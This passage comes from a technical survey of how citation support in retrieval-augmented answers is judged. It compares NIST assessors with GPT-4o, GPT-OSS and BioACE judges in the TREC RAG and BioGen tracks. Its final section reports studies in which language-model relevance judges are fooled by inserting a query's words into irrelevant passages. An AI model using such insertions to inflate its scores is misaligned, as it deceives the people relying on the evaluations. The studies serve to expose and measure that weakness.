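AutoAIS separates full support from none very well but is much worse at separating partial support from none. It gave a score of 0.0004 to a citation for the sentence "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership". Annotators graded this citation as partial support because the source discussed love and growth. A program that turns such scores into 0 or 1 will count many partly supporting citations as giving no support.

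BERTScore's result in the first column is more troubling. It measures how similar two texts are in meaning and doesn't check whether one follows from the other, yet it does almost as well as AutoAIS. Its underlying language model had trained on entailment data, which may have helped, but the likely reason is that many of the non-supporting chunks were easy to reject. A chunk counted as supporting only if it contained the evidence that annotators had copied out, so the rest probably included many passages on other topics. A score of 92.6 on this test is therefore poor evidence that a metric can reject a source that is merely on a related topic.

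There is some direct evidence that entailment models give higher scores to text that is similar to a claim but doesn't support it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a sentence listed treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, including wrist splinting. The cited text was similar but did not mention those treatments. Annotators graded it as no support, but AutoAIS gave it a middling score. AutoAIS made the reverse error with a sentence about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. It scored the supporting passage, which referred only to "the same drugs", at 0.055. Splitting the page into chunks may be part of the reason, if the drugs' full name was in an earlier chunk.

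Two hand-picked cases cannot show how common such errors are, but Yue and colleagues' artificial test examples come closer to an experiment. They made many of their contradictions by taking a supported answer and swapping one name, either in the answer or in the source. The two texts then share nearly all their words but still conflict. Models trained on entailment and fact-checking data did much worse on contradictions than on extrapolatory examples, where the source has too little information. The best model overall, a version of Vicuna 13B, had an F1 of 49 on contradictions and 79 on extrapolatory examples. When models missed a contradiction, they mostly labelled it attributable. This would be expected if they rely on shared words, although wrong labels may explain some of the difficulty, since only 84% of a sample of 50 examples fitted their category.

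TRUE's training data seem to have been chosen with this problem in mind. They include PAWS, a set of sentence pairs made by scrambling words so that similar wording can have a different meaning, and VitaminC, which pairs claims with contrasting evidence. Even with that training, AutoAIS gave the carpal tunnel citation partial credit.

### What stronger verifiers have improved

Stronger language models have helped most in detecting citations whose sources give insufficient evidence for the claim. On Yue and colleagues' New Bing examples, moving from ChatGPT to GPT-4 raised the F1 for these "extrapolatory" citations from 53 to 90. The F1 for contradictions rose from 21 to only 45, or to 53 when GPT-4 also saw three worked examples. The gain depends heavily on the model and the test. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and the best small trained models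 beat GPT-4 on Yue and colleagues' artificial examples.

Partial support can be handled more simply by splitting a sentence into single facts and checking each one. "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial" contains the size of the fall and the year. If the cited passage gives the figure without the year, a yes-or-no model should output 1 for the first fact and 0 for the second, so the sentence is partially supported. MiRAGE, the framework for answers based on video, already works this way. The design passage can get credit for the year if it mentions 2021, but it still scores 0 for the 30% fall, which is the fact a reader would click the link to check.

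## The TREC RAG track: human and model judges of support

TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical name for producing grounded answers, had people and a language model judge the same citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared about 11,000 labels from NIST's assessors with labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They concluded that model judges "can be a reliable alternative" to people. Their evidence mostly supports this for ranking systems, but it is much weaker for measuring what share of a system's citations support the sentences they are attached to.

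### One citation per sentence

The labels cover 45 runs on 36 questions. The questions came from recent Bing searches and called for long answers; one was "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". For each sentence of an answer, an assessor read a cited passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full, partial or no support. Assessors produced 6,742 labels from scratch on 22 of the questions. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, which produced 4,165 more.

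The assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first citation in each sentence. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, and the budget didn't allow people to read them all. The organisers preferred to cover more questions rather than have every citation judged on a few.

The track turns the labels into *weighted precision* and *weighted recall*, with half a mark for partial support. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, *m* of them have a citation, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the mark for the first citation in sentence *i* (or 0 if it has none). Then

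$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Recall is precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a citation. In the track's three-sentence example, that share is two thirds, so a precision of 0.75 gives a recall of 0.5. If every sentence has a citation, the two scores are equal, as they are for nearly half of the 2024 runs.

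Precision can't penalize citing too much when only the first citation counts, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as doing so. A sentence with one good citation followed by 19 useless ones gets full marks. But counting only the first citation lowers the scores of sentences that combine sources. If the first cited passage gives the heart drug's 30% fall and the second gives the year of the trial, the sentence gets only 0.5, although the two passages together support all of it.

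### A scale with no place for on-topic failures

The assessors and GPT-4o worked with slightly different definitions of the three grades:

| Grade | Definition for the assessors | Definition for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full Support | The passage agrees with and supports all the information in the sentence | The passage supports all the information |
| Partial Support | The passage agrees with and supports some of the information but not the rest | The passage supports some parts, and others are missing |
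| No Support | The passage is "completely irrelevant and does not support any part of the answer sentence" | The passage "does not support any part of the statement" |

Read literally, the assessors' scale has no grade for a source that is on a related topic but doesn't support the sentence citing it. The design passage from the heart-drug example is not "completely irrelevant" to a sentence about the trial's result, but it doesn't support any of the result. The 13% passage doesn't fit the scale either. To grade these passages, the assessor has to ignore half of the definition of "No Support" or stretch "Partial Support" to cover a passage that supports nothing.

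People chose "No Support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o, whose prompt doesn't mention relevance, even though this wording should have pushed them towards "Partial Support". NIST trained its assessors, so perhaps they learned to disregard the word "irrelevant". The scale still loses information, because "No Support" covers contradictions, on-topic passages that give no support, and passages on other subjects. Nobody can therefore use the 2,338 "No Support" labels that assessors assigned from scratch to find out how often a system cites a page that is merely on the right subject.

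### Where people and GPT-4o disagreed

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, breaks down the labels that assessors made from scratch. Each cell below is a share of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
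| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The two judges chose the same grade for 56% of the pairs. Based on the totals, chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. That is low, but kappa is a harsh measure for an ordered scale because it counts a disagreement between partial and full support as heavily as one between none and full. GPT-4o's grade was higher than the assessor's for 31% of the pairs and lower for 13%.

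GPT-4o's "Partial Support" grade is the least informative of the three. When GPT-4o gave it, the assessor had chosen "No Support" 42% of the time, "Partial Support" 33% and "Full Support" 25%.

Thakur and colleagues read through examples and found one reason, which is that GPT-4o can give partial support when a passage shares the theme of a sentence but supports none of it. The system then earns half a mark for citing a passage that is relevant but not supporting. They do not report how often this happened. Many of these cases are probably in the largest group of disagreements, where GPT-4o chose partial and the assessor chose none, but that group also includes pairs in which the assessor overlooked something.

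### The credit for partial support

Anyone who turns these labels into a single rate has to decide how much partial support is worth. The assessors gave 2,752 full, 1,652 partial and 2,338 "No Support" labels. GPT-4o gave 3,110, 2,421 and 1,211. The three obvious rules produce very different comparisons:

| Credit for partial support | Assessors | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only full support counts) | 41% | 46% | 5 points |
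| 0.5 (the track's rule) | 53% | 64% | 11 points |
| 1 (any support counts) | 65% | 82% | 17 points |

GPT-4o gave 358 more full grades than the assessors and 769 more partial ones. With a credit of *c* for partial support, the gap is therefore

$$\frac{358 + 769c}{6{,}742} \approx 5.3 + 11.4c \ \text{ percentage points}$$

The choice of *c* can triple the gap even with the same labels. These rates pool all the pairs instead of averaging the runs' scores, so a run with long answers counts for more than a run with short ones.

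GPT-4o and the assessors also disagreed about full support more often than the 5-point gap at the top of the table suggests. GPT-4o gave full support to 15.7% of the pairs when the assessor had not, and withheld it from 10.4% when the assessor had given it, so the differences largely cancel. If partial support also counts, they disagree about a similar share of the pairs (25% instead of 26%), but mostly in one direction. GPT-4o found some support in 21.0% of the pairs where the assessor found none, and the reverse happened in only 4.3%. If an evaluator reports only that a model agrees with people on three quarters of citations, readers can't tell whether the disagreements cancel or mostly go one way.

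### Rankings of the runs

GPT-4o did much better at ranking the runs. On the questions that assessors labelled from scratch, Thakur and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.88 for weighted precision and 0.89 for weighted recall. With 45 runs, a tau of 0.88 means that GPT-4o and the assessors put nearly 60 of the 990 pairs of runs in opposite orders. But when each run's score on each question counts separately, tau for precision falls to 0.47, so GPT-4o is a poor guide to which of two systems better supported its answer to a particular question.

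A stable ranking doesn't validate the scores behind it, as the TREC-4 experiment showed for relevance. GPT-4o raised some runs' scores much more than others. Its precision score was less than 1 point above the assessors' for one ielab run, but 19 points above theirs for the run ICL-mistral. The assessors scored ICL-mistral slightly below another run, BEST_cot_gpt3.5 (0.267 against 0.291), while GPT-4o scored it well above (0.454 against 0.329).

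At least one large difference is probably due to missing human labels. The run webis-manual scored 0.70 with GPT-4o and less than 0.15 with the assessors, but the published tables list about 14 sentences per answer for this run under GPT-4o and fewer than two under the assessors. This suggests that most of its answers have no human labels. Without such gaps, the rankings might agree slightly better.

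A model judge could also favour its own writing. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for caution in *Auto-Judge*, a benchmark for comparing model judges. They also warn about circularity, where a system scores well because it works much like its judge, and about models that have already seen the test data in training. The 2024 scores allow a small check for favouritism, because the organisers submitted two baselines that seem to differ only in the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o scored its own answers 9 points higher than the assessors did (0.74 against 0.65), and those by Cohere's Command R+ 14 points higher (0.78 against 0.64). This is only one pair of runs, but it shows no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own answers.

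### A third opinion on the disagreements

When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, the assessor may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 15 disagreements per question, 537 in all after a few dropped out, and had another person grade them from scratch. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, also graded them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o. The table gives Cohen's kappa, and the share of exact matches where the study reports it.

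| New judge | Match with GPT-4o | Match with NIST's assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Person, from-scratch questions | 0.29 (51%) | −0.03 (31%) |
| Person, edited questions | 0.27 (52%) | 0.07 (37%) |
| Llama 3.1, from-scratch questions | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, edited questions | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the questions judged from scratch, the new human judge matched NIST's assessors no more often than would be expected by chance. This is the main argument for trusting GPT-4o and good evidence that the assessors' labels are an imperfect standard.

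It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o could replace the assessors. A sample of disagreements can show which judge the new person sided with more often, but not how often either judge was right overall. On the from-scratch questions, GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on 44% of the pairs. The new person sided with GPT-4o on 51% of those and with the assessors on 31%. That puts GPT-4o about 9 points ahead over all pairs (0.44 × 0.20), because the pairs on which they agreed add the same amount to both. If the new person would have confirmed 90% of the agreed labels, the overall match would be 73% with GPT-4o and 64% with the assessors. With 70% confirmed, the matches would be 62% and 53%. Nobody regraded the agreed pairs, so the sample missed any mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, such as wrongly accepting an on-topic passage.

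The result also depends on one person's standards. This person found full support in half of the sample, while GPT-4o found partial support in about half and the assessors found none in 47%. A lenient judge will tend to agree with the more lenient of two others, which was usually GPT-4o, so a stricter judge might have agreed with the assessors more often.

Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is only weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are correct. As Thakur and colleagues note, it suggests that different language models tend to choose similar labels. If both models tend to credit a citation for sharing a theme with the answer, they will make the same mistakes.

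### Mistakes by people and by GPT-4o

The assessors did make mistakes, though, mostly through careless reading. They sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One answer said that Taylor Swift and the singer Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor chose "No Support".

Some assessors made the opposite mistake and accepted a passage that didn't support the sentence. One gave "Full Support" to a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles. The cited passage introduces a list of her relationships, but the excerpt printed in the study never mentions Styles. GPT-4o correctly chose "No Support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about the subject. Someone who knows a claim is true can easily accept a page on the same subject as evidence for it. GPT-4o's prompt guards against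 this with a version of the "according to the source" test from AIS.

Besides wrongly giving credit for a shared theme, GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same thing. It could also miss information at the end of a sentence, which led it to assign a rating of full support too often.

Not every error the study lists is clear-cut. In one example, a sentence makes a claim about "some partners", but the passage reports it of only one. Thakur and colleagues count "Full Support" as the right label and GPT-4o's "Partial Support" as a mistake. GPT-4o's label seems at least as good, because full support requires the passage to support all the information in the sentence. If careful readers can't settle a case like this, some of the 44% disagreement is about the boundaries between grades, and a more accurate judge wouldn't remove it.

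### When assessors see the model's label

On the 14 questions where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, exact agreement was 72%, compared with 56% on the other questions, and the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.57. The higher agreement isn't evidence that GPT-4o is accurate, because the assessors' labels were no longer independent of its labels. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from seeing the label, because no question went through both procedures and the two sets of questions differed. GPT-4o chose partial support for 32% of the pairs on the 14 questions and 36% on the others.

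Agreement with GPT-4o rose the most for partial support. Assessors working from scratch matched 33% of its partial support labels, while assessors who could see those labels kept 59% of them. Agreement rose from 66% to 76% for full support and from 76% to 84% for no support. Assessors may have deferred to the model when they were unsure, but seeing its labels could also have prompted them to look again for missing details.

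According to Thakur and colleagues, assessors who saw GPT-4o's label tended to accept it unless it was obviously wrong. The person who re-judged the disagreements on these questions sided with GPT-4o in 52% of them and with the assessors in 37%. If the assessors had changed only obviously wrong labels, that person should have sided with them more often. Some of their corrections evidently made the labels worse, at least by that person's standards.

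Agreement on the ranking of runs was lower here than on the from-scratch questions, with a tau of 0.79 for precision and 0.82 for recall. This may be entirely because averages over 14 questions are noisier than averages over 22.

The organisers also tried showing assessors a model's relevance labels. In some conditions listed on NIST's data page, *2024 RAG Search Track*, the assessor knew what grade UMBRELA, a model that judges relevance, had given the document. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that this did not appear to bring the results closer to fully manual ones. Human assessors were stricter than the model on relevance too. The benefit of showing assessors a model's label is therefore doubtful.

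### The 2025 round

The 2025 round kept the passage collection, the half mark for partial support and the rule of judging one citation per sentence. It also kept "completely irrelevant" in the definition of "No Support". The questions became longer, and the organisers dropped the editing of model labels. NIST's assessors judged support on 17 questions, and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, judged the same questions separately.

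In their overview of the round, Upadhyay and colleagues report that the two rankings of runs agreed well, and they call GPT-OSS a "reliable surrogate" for people in ranking runs. But across the 55 runs scored by both GPT-OSS and people, weighted precision averaged about 13 points higher with GPT-OSS as the judge. The newer judge was thus no closer to the assessors' rates than GPT-4o had been, although the questions and systems had also changed. Both models are far behind today's best, so the gap may be a different size with current models.

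The excess also varied widely between runs. The assessors gave cluster-generation a precision of 0.75 and lg_nt_q4d12l3_c only 0.49, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.79 and 0.80. A developer using GPT-OSS to choose between these two systems would have missed a difference of about 25 points.

In a separate task, teams submitted automatic grades for how relevant passages were to the questions, on the track's scale from 0 to 4. The best entries' agreement with NIST's assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34. This is hard to compare with the 56% exact agreement on support in 2024, because it seems to count pairs of passages that the entry and the assessors put in the same order. The track reports it even for entries that used a different scale. Kappa allows a better comparison, and it was at most 0.21, against about 0.33 for GPT-4o on support. The entry with the highest kappa used GPT-OSS 120B, the same model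 that judged support. Deciding how many parts of a long question a passage answers in detail may be harder than checking the passage against one sentence.

Li and Yu's run, described in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, received the highest support score from the assessors, 0.84. Their program picked out clauses that shared words with the question, and a GPT model then tidied the wording. Each sentence cited the one passage it had come from. As with the copied answers in ALCE, this made the sentences easy to support but not very useful. The run came last of 20, with 6%, in the track's fully manual check of how many essential facts an answer contained.

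Li and Yu's main system had a language model write claims from several passages. It included 21% of the essential facts but scored only 0.58 for support. That score covers 14 questions and the other system's covers 17, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The main system also cited almost two passages per sentence, but the track judged only the first, so evidence in the second didn't count toward its score. When the same GPT model shortened the main system's answers from an average of 264 words to 213 without changing the citations, the support score rose to 0.69, presumably because the shorter sentences had fewer details for the cited passages to support.

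## The TREC BioGen track: labelling "on topic but neutral" separately

BioGen, a TREC track started in 2024 on health questions, has a separate label for citations that are on topic but neutral, which the RAG track's three-level scale lacks. Systems answer questions such as "Are there ways to prevent sleep apnea or treat it naturally?" and cite up to three papers per sentence from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Assessors see only a paper's title and abstract, so a claim may count as unsupported even if the evidence is in the full text.

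### From the sentence to the label

TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* set out the assessor's work in five steps:

1. Decide whether the answer as a whole addresses the question. If it doesn't, go to the next answer.
2. Decide whether each sentence is interpretable to a health professional. Skip it if, for example, a pronoun could refer to two things.
3. Pick out the sentence's *assertions*, or single facts, leaving out definitions of medical terms.
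4. In each cited abstract, select the sentence or sentences that bear on the assertion.
5. Choose one of four labels for the relation between the abstract and the assertion.

The fourth step makes the labels easier to check, because a later reader can see which sentence the assessor relied on.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | At least one sentence "supports/agrees with the statement" | Claim: pain medication works after a hip replacement. Abstract: opioids were the mainstay of pain control around surgery. |
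| Contradicts | At least one sentence "disagrees with the assertion or states its opposite" | Claim: pain falls steadily after the operation. Abstract: pain rose for three days after the first week. |
| Neutral | "topically relevant, but lacks any information to validate or invalidate the assertion" | Claim: pain falls steadily after the operation. Abstract: how surgeons choose an artificial hip. |
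| Not Relevant | "not relevant to the sentence" | Claim: pain falls steadily after the operation. Abstract: enlarged tonsils in children. |

The first two examples are based on the guidelines, and the last two are invented. For the claim that the heart drug cut admissions by 30%, the design passage would be labelled Neutral and the 13% passage would be labelled Contradicts.

### Two rounds of labels

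The first round had 65 questions and 30 runs from five teams, according to *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024). Forty of the questions came from members of the public who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine. That round also tightened the definition of Supports to require that no other sentence in the abstract contradict the claim.

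*A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the labels for those 40 questions. Clinicians working for the company Centaur Labs assigned them, with at least three people voting on each. They found that 5,489 of 8,111 citations (68%) supported the sentence that cited them.

The second round had two tasks and 87 runs from 15 teams, as Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. One task was again to answer questions with citations, using 30 new questions. Experts began assessing 30 of the runs for this task and finished 17, including the organisers' baseline.

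The track builds several scores from the labels. If *S*, *C*, *N* and *I* are the numbers of citations labelled Supports, Contradicts, Neutral and Not Relevant, and *T* is their total, then

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad \text{contradict rate} = \frac{C}{T} \qquad \text{document precision} = \frac{S + C + N}{T}$$

Document precision is therefore the share of citations that are on topic, whether or not they support anything. A fourth score, *citation coverage*, is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation.

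Subtracting the first two scores from the third gives an estimate of the Neutral share, and whatever is left over is Not Relevant. These are the averages for the runs that cited papers and had full expert labels:

| Label | 2024 (28 runs) | 2025 (17 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 61% | 63% |
| Contradicts | 2% | 3% |
| Neutral (estimated) | 7% | 18% |
| Not Relevant (estimated) | 29% | 15% |

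The last two rows are rough. The support rate counts citations, but document precision seems to count distinct papers, and for one 2024 run the subtraction gives a Neutral share of −3%. A run that cited nothing for a question also appears to score zero on document precision for that question, which inflates the Not Relevant share.

The clinicians agreed least on Neutral. When Supports was the winning label, an average of 82% of them had voted for it, compared with 68% for Contradicts and 60% for Neutral. A majority requires more than half of the votes, so Neutral usually won narrowly.

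The figure for Not Relevant was 100%, which is hard to believe. If the estimate above is even half right, the label covered around a thousand citations, and people who often disagreed about Neutral would have had to agree on every one. Perhaps many of these labels came from a rule rather than a vote.

### What is lost when Neutral and Not Relevant are merged

Two runs from the 2025 team uniud show why separate labels are useful. Judging by their names, the runs used the same language model to write the answers and differed only in how they searched. One used *dense search*, which compares numerical representations of what texts mean, and the other used keyword search.

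| Experts' labels | Dense search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 23% | 29% |
| Contradicts | 3% | 1% |
| Neutral (estimated) | 24% | 43% |
| Not Relevant (estimated) | 50% | 26% |
| Neutral and Not Relevant merged | 74% | 70% |

The separate labels show that keyword search roughly halved the share of off-topic papers, but most of the additional on-topic papers didn't support the sentences that cited them. Merging the labels hides this change, because about seven in ten citations are useless with either search method. A developer should fix the search in the first run, while the larger problem in the second is that the model cites papers that don't support its claims.

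A Neutral label doesn't prove that the model misread its source, though. The search may have found only papers that were on topic but didn't support the sentence, leaving the model with nothing better to cite. To find out, the developer would have to check whether any other paper the search returned supported the sentence.

The track's automatic judge merges the two labels when it scores generated answers. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes this judge, which the track used with the language model Llama 3.3. For the 2025 answers, the model could choose only Supports, Contradicts or Neutral.

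The larger problem is how often it chose Supports. Across the 17 runs that the experts finished, its average support rate was 89%, compared with the experts' 63%. The experts had judged 85% of the cited papers to be on topic, so the model's support rate was much closer to their rate of topical relevance than to their rate of support. For the two uniud runs, the difference changes the conclusion:

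| | Dense search | Keyword search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, according to experts | 50% | 74% | +23 points |
| Supports, according to experts | 23% | 29% | +7 points |
| Supports, according to BioACE | 41% | 77% | +36 points |

A judge that accepts on-topic papers as support would produce this pattern, though averages can't show which citations the model accepted. A developer who trusted the model would have concluded that keyword search nearly doubled the support rate.

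BioACE's ranking of systems by citation support rate also agreed poorly with the experts' ranking. On the 2024 labels, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.28 to 0.39, depending on the set-up. In the RAG track, GPT-4o's tau for precision was 0.88. When Gupta and colleagues tuned the cut-off for models that output a score, the best cut-off tended to be as low as possible. Most citations in the data supported their sentence, so a judge could do well by accepting nearly everything.

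### Searching for papers that contradict a claim

The other 2025 task was to find evidence for and against a claim. Systems received 194 sentences from answers that experts had written for the 2024 questions, along with papers already known to support them. For each sentence, they had to find up to three new supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones among 26.8 million abstracts. Systems get credit here for finding contradicting papers, which count as bad citations in a generated answer.

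Experts checked 244 abstracts, covering ten of the questions and one run from each team. The organisers' baseline had the best precision for contradicting papers, at 8.3%. Three of the eight runs found no contradicting papers.

A paper that contradicts a claim looks much like one that supports it. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe a GE HealthCare team's approach to this problem. They argue that dense search can give a claim and its negation nearly the same representation.

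The team tested five designs on SciFact, a set of 5,183 abstracts with labels for support and contradiction. They scored each design by *mean reciprocal rank*. A design gets 1 if the first correct paper is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Design | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
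| Dense search with 25 negated versions of the query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The filter keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", and an entailment model then identifies which of those contradict the claim. The team chose the last design partly because a dense index of all PubMed would have needed too much memory and computing.

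Sahoo and colleagues blame dense search for the poor results on contradictions, but their results don't really support this. With the filter, dense search found contradictions slightly better than keyword search did. Their worked example shows another likely cause of the 0.023. The claim is that a protein called ALDH1 goes with better outcomes in breast cancer, and the abstract links it to a poor prognosis. When the entailment model checked the claim against the abstract, it gave contradiction a probability of 0.99. But in this design the model also checked the abstract against the claim, and there it gave entailment a probability of 1.00. Averaging the two directions left contradiction and entailment about tied, so a plain contradiction got a mediocre score.

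The final design also depended on checking single sentences. Running the entailment model on whole abstracts instead lowered the score for contradictions from 0.750 to 0.156, presumably because the other sentences obscure the one that conflicts with the claim.

A filter for negation can also miss contradictions that contain no negation. It would discard the 13% passage, which contradicts the 30% claim without a "no" or a "not".

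On the real task, the team's precision for contradicting papers was only 5%. PubMed has about 5,000 times as many abstracts as SciFact, so a system has far more chances to pick a wrong one. Some of the sentences also probably have no contradicting papers, because experts wrote them from published evidence. One merely describes cannabidiol as a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis. A system scores zero on such a sentence if it returns any paper, so the low figures don't measure how many real contradictions the systems missed.

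### Where Neutral ends and support begins

None of the four labels covers partial support. One sentence in the 2024 data claims that four therapies reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The cited abstract covers two of them, and the official label is Neutral. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to check biomedical citations, which labelled this one as partial agreement. Two annotators who reviewed a sample of the model's supposed errors accepted its answer. The BioGen data had the most cases where the model found partial agreement or disagreement and the official label was Neutral.

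The therapy example doesn't fit the track's definition of Neutral, because the abstract validates half of the sentence. But labelling it Supports would be worse, because a reader would expect evidence for all four therapies.

Under the guidelines, each assertion gets its own label, which avoids this problem and would give two Supports and two Neutrals here. But the 2024 round treated each sentence as a single assertion.

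BioACE does split sentences into facts in one of its set-ups, but its rules for combining the results conflict. Under one rule, a citation supports the sentence if it supports at least one fact and contradicts none. Under another, it is Neutral if it contradicts none and leaves at least one fact unsupported. The therapy citation meets both conditions. The model's prompt contains a third rule, which requires support for every fact.

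Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning. In the guidelines' example of a contradiction, the original answer says that pain falls consistently "in the first week", but the assertion taken from it leaves out those words. The contradicting abstract reports that pain rose *after* the first week, which conflicts with the shortened assertion but not with the original sentence.

The example for Supports is doubtful too. It presumably goes with the claim that pain medication has been found effective after hip replacements. The fact that opioids were the mainstay of pain control shows that doctors relied on them, but not that anyone had found them effective. A strict assessor using the "according to the source" test would reject this citation and, under BioGen's labels, mark it Neutral.

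Some other guidelines have a middle grade for such cases. *MedCite* (2025), which also covers citations to PubMed abstracts, says a citation may count as partial support if the abstract discusses a class of treatments and the sentence names one treatment in that class. If an abstract reported that drugs in the same class as the heart drug had reduced admissions, a BioGen assessor would have to choose between Supports and Neutral.

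For the 2025 search task, BioGen's experts had a fifth label, "partially supporting". Across the eight runs they judged, precision for supporting papers averaged 28% when only full support counted and 55% when partial support also counted. The published formulas seem to use different denominators for the two figures, which could explain some of the increase. Even so, partial support was evidently common, and some citations labelled Neutral in 2024 probably belonged in this category.

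## Model judges that reward shared words

Model judges in both TREC tracks found support more often than people did, and GPT-4o sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that matched the sentence only in theme. A judge that relied on shared words would often make this mistake, because a passage on the right subject tends to repeat many of the claim's words. Researchers have tested model judges in some detail for reliance on shared words, though mostly when the judges were rating relevance to a search query.

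### How often small models overrate passages

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the relevance judgments of four small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B) with those of NIST's assessors. The passages came from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query, with grade 1 for passages that seem related but don't answer it. The models gave each passage a binary label and a grade from 0 to 3, and also chose the more relevant of two passages. For the binary label, human grades of 0 and 1 counted as not relevant.

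| Range across models and years | Label too high | Label too low | Kappa with assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 19–45% | 2–11% | 0.16–0.42 |
| Graded | 45–67% | 5–12% | 0.09–0.24 |

The binary percentages understate how often the models overrate irrelevant passages, because they are shares of all passages, including the relevant ones, which a binary label can't overrate. The published kappas imply that people judged about 27% of the 2019 passages and 15% of the 2020 ones relevant, so the models accepted between 22% and 52% of the passages that people rejected.

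The models overrated passages less often with binary labels than on a four-point scale, so Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be better suited to binary labels. But a four-point scale has more ways to overrate a passage. When the researchers merged the models' grades into two classes, overrating was lower than when they had asked for a binary label directly. Perhaps the graded scale helped by giving the models a grade for passages that are on topic but don't contain an answer. Most of the errors on the graded scale were small, and the models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade.

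Each model judged every pair of passages in both orders. The models preferred the worse passage both times in 4 to 10% of pairs, and changed their choice with the order in 24 to 45%. Yu and colleagues call a changed choice a tie and count it as overrating the worse passage. That seems doubtful, because a model that always picked the first passage would tie on every pair without overrating anything. The ties are better evidence that the models were sensitive to position.

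The models' confidence (the probability they assigned to their chosen label) did not help identify the errors. In the graded task, it averaged at least 0.87 on passages they wrongly accepted, about the same as on passages they correctly accepted.

### Adding the query's words to an irrelevant passage

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) examined relevance labels from nine models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for passages it correctly rejected. This difference is a clue to why GPT-4 made errors, but the shared words may not be the cause, because passages with more of them are usually also closer to the topic.

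The team therefore added the query to unrelated passages. Some were strings of 100 random words, and others were real passages that both NIST's assessor and the model had rated irrelevant. With a short prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the random strings that contained the whole query. It misjudged random strings less often when the query's words were scattered through them. It misjudged real passages more often, but usually gave them only grade 1. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the nine models.

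A random string has no meaning, so any credit it gets must come from the query it contains. This isolates the error, but it can't show how often the error affects ordinary search results, which are rarely random words. The real passages are closer to those results, but a passage that contains a question may seem to go on to answer it, so a higher grade may not come from matching words alone.

Ordinary agreement scores partly hid this weakness. Models and prompts with a higher kappa tended to make fewer errors on these tests (the correlation between kappa and error was −0.68), but the short prompt did well on kappa and badly on the tests. With the short prompt, 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" labels matched the assessors', but only 56% of its "relevant" labels did, so someone who can check only a few labels is better off checking the "relevant" ones.

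Yu and colleagues went further and separated a passage's words from its meaning. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the model had rated irrelevant:

| Added sentence | Answers the query? | Has the query's words? | Resulting grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in other words | Yes | No | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| A remark that lists the query's words | No | Yes | Gemma's were similar to those in the first row; Qwen's were mostly 0 |
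| The query itself | No | Yes, in order | Gemma's were mostly 3; Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant |

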